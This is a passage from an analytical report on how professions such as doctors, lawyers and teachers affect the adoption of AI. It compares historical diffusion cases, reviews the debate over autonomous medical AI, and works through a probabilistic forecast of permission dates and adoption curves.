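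Lawyers' duties have evidently not stopped them from using AI, and the largest firms have nearly finished adopting it. The duties may have kept lawyers from using it for some tasks, such as unchecked legal research, where caution was sensible. Unauthorised-practice rules probably restrict companies that want to sell legal advice directly to the public, but the surveys cover lawyers and firms, so they don't measure how many such services the rules have prevented.

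There is less evidence about clients who bypass lawyers than about those who bypass therapists. People are free to use a chatbot for a legal dispute, and New York expects them to bring the results to court, but neither fact shows how many people use chatbots instead of lawyers. Counting AI-written filings would not show this either, because many people represented themselves before chatbots existed. A more useful measure is the share of people with a legal problem who hire a lawyer. If that share stayed level while chatbot use grew, AI would mostly be helping people who had nobody to ask.

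## Comparing the cases and building gatekeepers into forecasts

In four of the eight cases the profession played more than one role. In all eight, its influence on adoption is harder to measure than adoption itself, so the last column of the table rates only the evidence about that influence.

| Case | Profession's role | Who gained from adoption | Could clients bypass the profession? | Speed | Evidence on the profession's influence |
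|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid corn in Iowa | Recommender | Farmer and seed company | Yes, through salesmen | 4.3 years from 10% to 90% | Weak: memories, no comparison group |
| Farm advice in Malawi and by chatbot | Recommender | Farmer | Yes, with a phone | 8–11% of other farmers using pits in year three | Strong for Malawi, weak for chatbots |
| Tetracycline and Covid vaccines | User, recommender and authoriser | Patient | Not for tetracycline | About 11 months for the drug | Weak for the drug, strong for the vaccines |
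| Electronic records and OpenEvidence | User | Insurers and patients (records), doctor (OpenEvidence) | Patients can ask a chatbot | About 7 years; 14–16 months | Moderate |
| Radiology AI | User and authoriser | Hospital, if it saves labour | No | Half of radiologists use some | Moderate |
| Utah prescription renewals | Authoriser | Patient and company | Only with the state's waiver | No autonomous service by summer 2026 | Good on permission, none on speed |
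| AI in schools | User and recommender | Teacher, in hours saved | Yes, for homework | 3–3.6 years for teachers' own use | Weak: surveys |
| Therapists and lawyers | User and authoriser | Client, in cost and convenience | Yes, with free chatbots | 5–6 years for lawyers' own use | Weak: little before-and-after data |

Adoption was fastest where the person who decided also kept the benefit and needed nobody else's agreement. Iowa farmers kept the extra corn, and a doctor can use an answer from OpenEvidence before the patient leaves. Pit planting in Malawi fits this pattern worst. Farmers there kept any extra maize and could dig without asking anyone, but after three years only about one in ten used the pits. They probably could not tell in advance whether the pits would be worthwhile, and digging them takes work.

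Doctors, teachers and lawyers also took up AI for their own work much faster than they accepted AI working unsupervised. Electronic records fit this pattern least well because doctors took years to adopt them, although hospitals blamed money far more often than they blamed doctors.

Many clients who could reach a tool on their own did not wait for a professional. Pupils used chatbots for homework without a teacher showing them how, and people confided in chatbots that no therapist had recommended. Farm chatbots are the exception, since the largest group of Farmer.Chat's Kenyan users first heard of it from its maker's staff and training sessions.

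A profession's advice has had a modest effect where researchers have measured it properly. The Czech charts of doctors' opinions raised vaccination by about 4 percentage points. The largest exception is composting in Malawi, where extension workers who could earn a reward raised its use by 12.6 points, about three times as much.

Eight cases are too few to support a formula. Griliches used 132 districts to estimate the effects of just two influences on the spread of corn. The eight cases also favour technologies that spread, because those are more likely to be documented.

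### Evidence from hundreds of occupations

A larger comparison seems to show that the best-educated professions are holding back on AI. Lee, Cheon and Kim (*Who Delegates to AI?*, 2026) collected about 888,000 "skill" files from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Each file contains instructions for doing a particular job, written for an AI agent, a program that carries out a series of steps by itself. The researchers used a language model to score how similar each file's description was to each of about 18,000 task descriptions in the US government's occupational database. They then averaged the scores for each of 748 occupations, giving more weight to more important tasks.

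The resulting index runs from 0.04 for oral surgeons to 0.19 for computer programmers. It rises with pay among jobs that need a bachelor's degree but falls with pay among jobs that need a master's degree or more. In Lee and colleagues' regression, which adjusts for how well current AI tools suit each occupation's tasks, doubling the wage is associated with an index about 0.025 higher in the first group and about 0.013 lower in the second.

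The index measures how closely an occupation's tasks resemble files that people, mostly technical enthusiasts, chose to publish. It contains no information about what any doctor or lawyer did, so the finding does not show that highly paid professionals use AI agents less. A law firm with an excellent agent for reviewing contracts, for example, has good reasons to keep it private.

The averaging also skews the ranking. Every task's score is an average over all 888,000 files, so occupations whose work resembles the typical file rank higher. Suppose an ordinary file scores 0.05 for similarity to a certain dermatology task, and someone publishes 1,000 excellent skills that each score 0.8. The task's average would rise by less than 0.001. A profession could have plenty of good agents and still rank near the bottom.

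Manual work also explains part of the pattern. Five of the 20 lowest-scoring occupations are oral surgeons, podiatrists, prosthodontists, dermatologists and general dentists, who are all highly trained and work with their hands. The researchers' adjustment for AI's suitability should remove some of this effect, but their measure of suitability is rough.

Lee and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap but acknowledge that their data cannot separate them. Expert work may be hard to write down as instructions in advance, or professionals may be able to do so but prefer not to, since they control how fast outsiders can codify it. The researchers suggest watching whether the gap closes as agents improve, which would point to difficulty rather than reluctance. That test is imperfect because the gap could also close if more lawyers published their files, or persist because the law requires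 a signature.

A survey of actual use suggests the opposite. Henseke (2026), in *From Exposure to Adoption*, analysed face-to-face interviews with about 36,600 workers in 35 European countries in 2024. Overall, 12% used generative AI in their jobs, with national rates ranging from under 3% to about a quarter. Workers in occupations suited to AI were more likely to use it, and this link was stronger among graduates and among those with a say in how their workplace runs. Professionals tend to have both a degree and a say in their workplace.

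The two studies are compatible, since a lawyer can use a chatbot every day without delegating anything to an agent. Together they fit the pattern in the cases, where professionals are quick to use AI themselves but slow to hand work over to it. They do not justify applying a standard "profession discount" to forecasts of every kind of AI use.

### The dispute over how soon

The best-known recent forecast for medicine comes from Ezekiel Emanuel, a University of Pennsylvania professor and former White House health adviser, and three co-authors. In an August 2026 JAMA opinion article, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, they argued that AI already rivals or beats doctors at getting information from the patient, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic disease. They expect autonomous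 AI to be ready for some, "maybe many", medical workflows by 2030.

They also argued that keeping a doctor in charge will eventually make care worse, because doctors will overrule the AI when it is right. Suppose, as an invented example, that a reviewing doctor catches half of the AI's mistakes but wrongly overrules 1% of its correct decisions. The review would then add more errors than it removes once the AI is wrong in fewer than about 2% of cases.

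| AI's accuracy | Errors per 1,000 decisions, AI alone | Errors per 1,000 decisions, with doctor's review |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 59 |
| 98% | 20 | 20 |
| 99.9% | 1 | about 10 |

With these rates, review helps until the AI's accuracy reaches about 98% and does harm above that. The argument against the doctor's signature therefore depends on how accurate AI is with real patients and how good doctors are at spotting its errors.

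There is little evidence from real patients. Southwick (2026), in *Ezekiel Emanuel*, reports that the cardiologist Eric Topol considered the article's claim unproven because the studies behind it were mostly simulations. Two of the co-authors also have money at stake. Vinod Khosla was an early investor in OpenAI, and his son Neal runs Curai Health, a virtual primary care company.

Robert Wachter, a doctor whose book on medical AI the article criticised, raised a different objection. He accepts that AI will often beat doctors when given a tidy set of facts, but says patients usually don't know which of their symptoms matter. In an Oxford study, AI did much worse at diagnosis when lay people described the case to it than when it read a prepared summary. Emanuel and his co-author Abe Baker-Butler replied in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (Wachter 2026) that the lay people in that study were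 describing somebody else's illness, and that one described "the worst headache" of a patient's life as a bad one.

They preferred a study of 461 real visits in which AI questioned the patient online and suggested treatment. The AI's suggestions were better than the doctors', even though the doctors could see the AI's advice first. This is the stronger of the two studies for the question, although the doctors may not have read the advice. Wachter still thinks the article neglects what doctors do besides diagnosing and choosing treatment, and that patients will continue to want those things.

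Emanuel's 2030 date is a forecast of readiness, not of when AI will start treating large numbers of patients alone. He told Southwick that regulation, liability and payment all have to be settled before AI comes into widespread use, and that "none of them are set up".

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) treat those obstacles as central. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but at a pace that depends more on how fast people and organisations change than on how fast AI improves. Kapoor and Narayanan had made the related argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that the spread of AI in safety-critical fields lags decades behind its invention.

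Kapoor and colleagues criticise people who treat existing professions as fixed and expect technology to fit around them, and they count bans on AI legal advice as obstacles to progress. When someone points out that slow clinical trials will delay AI-designed drugs, Kapoor and colleagues want to ask whether trials could be faster. A forecaster who takes them seriously should therefore expect some of the rules to change.

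People who expected fast AI progress have recently made more accurate forecasts. Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He had expected AI to reach 32% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting political events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

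Most of these forecasts concerned test scores or company revenue. The one closest to adoption was the share of work tasks done with AI's help by the end of 2025. Most forecasters expected 4%, and the actual figure was 5.7%, so they were also too low here, but by far fewer points. Todd and most other forecasters also correctly expected no large effects on jobs or economic output by now. Mathematics is also a favourable field for AI, because a proof is right or wrong. Kapoor and colleagues see a widening gap between how well AI does on easily checked work and on open-ended work, and a consultation with a confused patient is closer to open-ended work.

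The scoring is a good reason to move forecasts of AI's abilities earlier, but a weaker reason to move forecasts of when it will be permitted. Utah relied on a study of urgent-care visits when it let an AI renew prescriptions, well before anyone had shown that the AI was better than a doctor. Illinois banned AI therapy while chatbots were improving, and New York and Los Angeles restricted pupils' use of AI in September 2026, when the tools were better than ever. As AI becomes more capable, permitting it becomes more useful, but opponents also have more to worry about.

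*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Some of that 69-year difference must come from the wording, since rephrasing a question about the same event shifted answers by 10 to 15 years. Even so, the respondents seem to have expected a long delay between ability and use, and nobody has a good way to check that expectation.

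### Four forecasts instead of one

A forecast of AI in a profession should first specify exactly who does what, how often, where and by when. *RFK Jr.'s AI claims spark physician backlash* (Landi, 2026) reports an estimate by the consultancy McKinsey that AI can already perform 16% to 22% of American outpatient care. The share that AI delivers with no clinician approving it is close to zero, but a headline could call either figure "AI's share of outpatient care".

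The forecaster should then make separate estimates for professionals' own use of AI, services that a professional delivers with AI, autonomous service and bypass, because these start at different times and have different causes. The table gives a possible past case for each.

| Quantity | What has to happen first | Past case for the speed |
|---|---|---|
| Professionals' own use | Little, if one person can start alone | OpenEvidence: 14–16 months from 10% to 90% |
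| Service delivered by a professional with AI | Somebody buys the tool, and somebody pays for its use | Computer-aided mammograms: about 74% of mammograms within a decade of Medicare's first extra payments |
| Autonomous service | The law, or a waiver, permits it | Eye screening: under 5% of patients with diabetes in the first five years |
| Bypass | A general chatbot is good enough and cheap | Homework: 48% to 62% of students in seven months |

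If homework use follows a logistic curve that ends at 100%, the seven-month rise implies that use would take about four and a half years to go from 10% to 90%. This estimate is rough because students answered in May and December, at different points in the school year.

The quantities also affect one another. Doctors who use AI daily may become more willing to let it work alone, or may see enough mistakes to oppose it. Bypass may make permission more likely, because legislators can argue that people are already using something worse. A forecaster can honestly leave these effects out if they disclose the omission.

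### Permission dates and the speed after permission

A forecast of autonomous service needs a probability for each possible permission date, including a probability that permission will not come before the forecast ends. Forecasters tend to leave out that last possibility, and it usually matters more than the exact year. They first need to find out who can grant permission. Utah's medical board could only advise, while the Texas board makes its own rules. It also matters whether permission can lapse. Utah's waiver for Doctronic initially ran for only a year.

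Emanuel and Wachter, who took opposite sides in the JAMA argument over whether doctors should stay in charge, joined Alon Bergman in calling for a licensing system for clinical AI similar to the one for doctors, according to Axios' *Future of Health Care*. A licence would probably take longer to arrive than a waiver but be harder to withdraw, so a forecast should give each its own probability.

To estimate how fast a technology will spread once it is permitted, the forecaster should choose a past case that resembles the new one in who gains, who has to buy it and how soon results show. A case from the same profession is often a poor choice. OpenEvidence and electronic records both involved American doctors, and one spread about five times as fast as the other. An autonomous service that a clinic must install and staff is more like eye screening than like OpenEvidence, even if its software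 is better. A service that patients reach on their own phones may spread faster, but they have to know about it and trust it. It is sensible to run the forecast with at least two past cases and see how far apart the answers are.

### Signs to watch

Sarma and colleagues advise planners to choose observable triggers in advance and ask conditional questions, such as how a forecast would change under a different policy. Four kinds of sign are worth following for autonomous AI in medicine.

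Billing codes show whether anyone will pay. American payment rules have no category for care delivered without a clinician, as epocrates, a reference service for clinicians, noted in its summary of the JAMA article. A general code for such care would be more important news than a code for one test, as the slow start of eye screening suggests.

Insurers' terms may be the most informative sign. An insurer that stops requiring a doctor's review and covers AI decisions at an ordinary price is risking its own money if those decisions are unsafe, which is better evidence of safety than a company's press release.

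Rulings by boards and regulators change when AI use is permitted, so each one should prompt a new forecast. *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (Owens, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on assessing generative AI devices somewhat as regulators assess doctors. A discussion paper is an early step, so it should change a forecast much less than proposed rules would.

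Clinical guidelines affect how many doctors and clinics offer a service once it is legal. AI eye screening spread slowly even with a professional endorsement, so guidelines are probably more useful for predicting the final level of adoption than an early surge.

Speeches deserve less weight in forecasts. The US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., said in September 2026 that AI can give a second opinion "much better informed than any doctor in the country". Landi reported that doctors objected. Neither the remark nor the objection changed who may prescribe. The AMA's *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026) is also a position statement, but it accepts that medical practice must evolve, which suggests that doctors' organisations may bargain over terms as well as resist.

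### A worked example

Suppose a company wants to offer an AI service that adjusts patients' blood pressure medicine in one American state, without a clinician approving each change. A forecaster wants to estimate how widely patients will use it in 2035. All the inputs below are invented.

The forecaster gives permission a 20% chance of coming in 2027, a 30% chance in 2029, a 30% chance in 2032, and a 20% chance of not coming by 2035. After permission, use follows a logistic curve that reaches half of its final level in four years and takes six years to rise from 10% to 90% of that level. The growth constant is therefore ln 81 / 6, or about 0.73 per year.

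| Permission date | Probability | Use in 2035, as a share of its final level |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 20% | 95% |
| 2029 | 30% | 81% |
| 2032 | 30% | 32% |
| Not by 2035 | 20% | 0% |

Expected use is the average of the last column, weighted by the probabilities:

0.2 × 95% + 0.3 × 81% + 0.3 × 32% + 0.2 × 0% ≈ 53%

A forecaster who assumed permission in 2027 would have answered 95%. Using the average of the three permission dates, about mid-2029, and allowing for the 20% chance of no permission gives 59%, which is closer but still too high. Because the curve bends, use calculated from the average date differs from the average of use calculated from each date.

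The 53% is a share of the final level of use, which needs its own estimate. If 40% of patients on blood pressure medicine would eventually use the service, expected use in 2035 is about 21% of those patients. A 10% chance that the state withdraws permission before 2035 would lower the 53% to 48%. The logistic curve starts at 5% of the final level on the day of permission, which is slightly too high unless a pilot has already enrolled people.

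Changing the speed makes a large difference, mostly through the date of the midpoint.

| Speed after permission | Expected use in 2035, as a share of its final level |
|---|---|
| 10–90 time 3 years, midpoint after 2 years | 74% |
| 10–90 time 3 years, midpoint after 4 years | 54% |
| 10–90 time 6 years, midpoint after 4 years | 53% |
| 10–90 time 12 years, midpoint after 8 years | 24% |

Halving the 10–90 time while leaving the midpoint four years after permission hardly changes the answer. The steeper curve gives higher adoption if permission came early and lower adoption if it came in 2032, and the two effects nearly cancel. Moving the midpoint earlier as well raises the answer to 74%, close to the 80% maximum that the chance of no permission allows.

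Even the slowest row may be too fast. It puts use at 25% of the final level five years after permission, but AI eye screening had reached fewer than 5% of patients with diabetes over a similar period. That is slower than the row's estimate unless screening's final level turns out to be below 20% of patients.

Bypass changes what the forecast is about. Patients cannot get a prescription from a general chatbot, but they can ask one whether to halve their tablets. Suppose a quarter of the people who would eventually use the official service, but do not yet have it, take a chatbot's advice about their medicine instead. The share relying on AI in 2035 is then

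53% + 0.25 × (100% − 53%) ≈ 65%

If permission never comes, 25% still rely on AI without the checks a state would impose, but a forecast of official use would show zero. A company planning to sell the service needs the 53% figure, while a health department worried about patients changing their own doses needs the 65% figure and, above all, the difference between the two.

The average of 53% also matches none of the four possibilities. If permission comes by 2029, which has a 50% chance, use in 2035 averages 87% of its final level. If it comes later or not at all, use averages 19%. A hospital that trained staff for 53% would be badly prepared either way. Todd made a similar mistake when AI progress could either stay on a faster trend or fall back to a slower one. Many of his forecasts lay halfway between the two, and progress stayed on the faster trend. The forecaster should report both results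 and their probabilities beside the average.

Splitting the forecast this way also makes it easier to revise. If 2027 passes without permission and nothing else changes, expected use in 2035 drops from 53% to 43%. If 2029 also passes without permission, it drops to 19%. Suppose instead that the state's regulator publishes draft rules for licensing medical AI, and the forecaster thinks this is twice as likely if permission will come by 2029 as if it won't. The chance of permission by 2029 then rises from 50% to 67%, and expected use rises from 53% to 64%.

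A national forecast has a narrower range than a state forecast only if states decide independently. For one state with these inputs, the standard deviation of use in 2035 is about 36 points. For the average of 50 equally sized states deciding independently, it would be about 5, and 53% would be a good forecast for the country. But states copy one another, as Rhode Island did with Illinois's AI therapy law, and a serious accident in one state could delay permission in most of the others. The range of possible national results could therefore be nearly as wide as a single state's, and a forecaster who assumed independent decisions would be far too confident.
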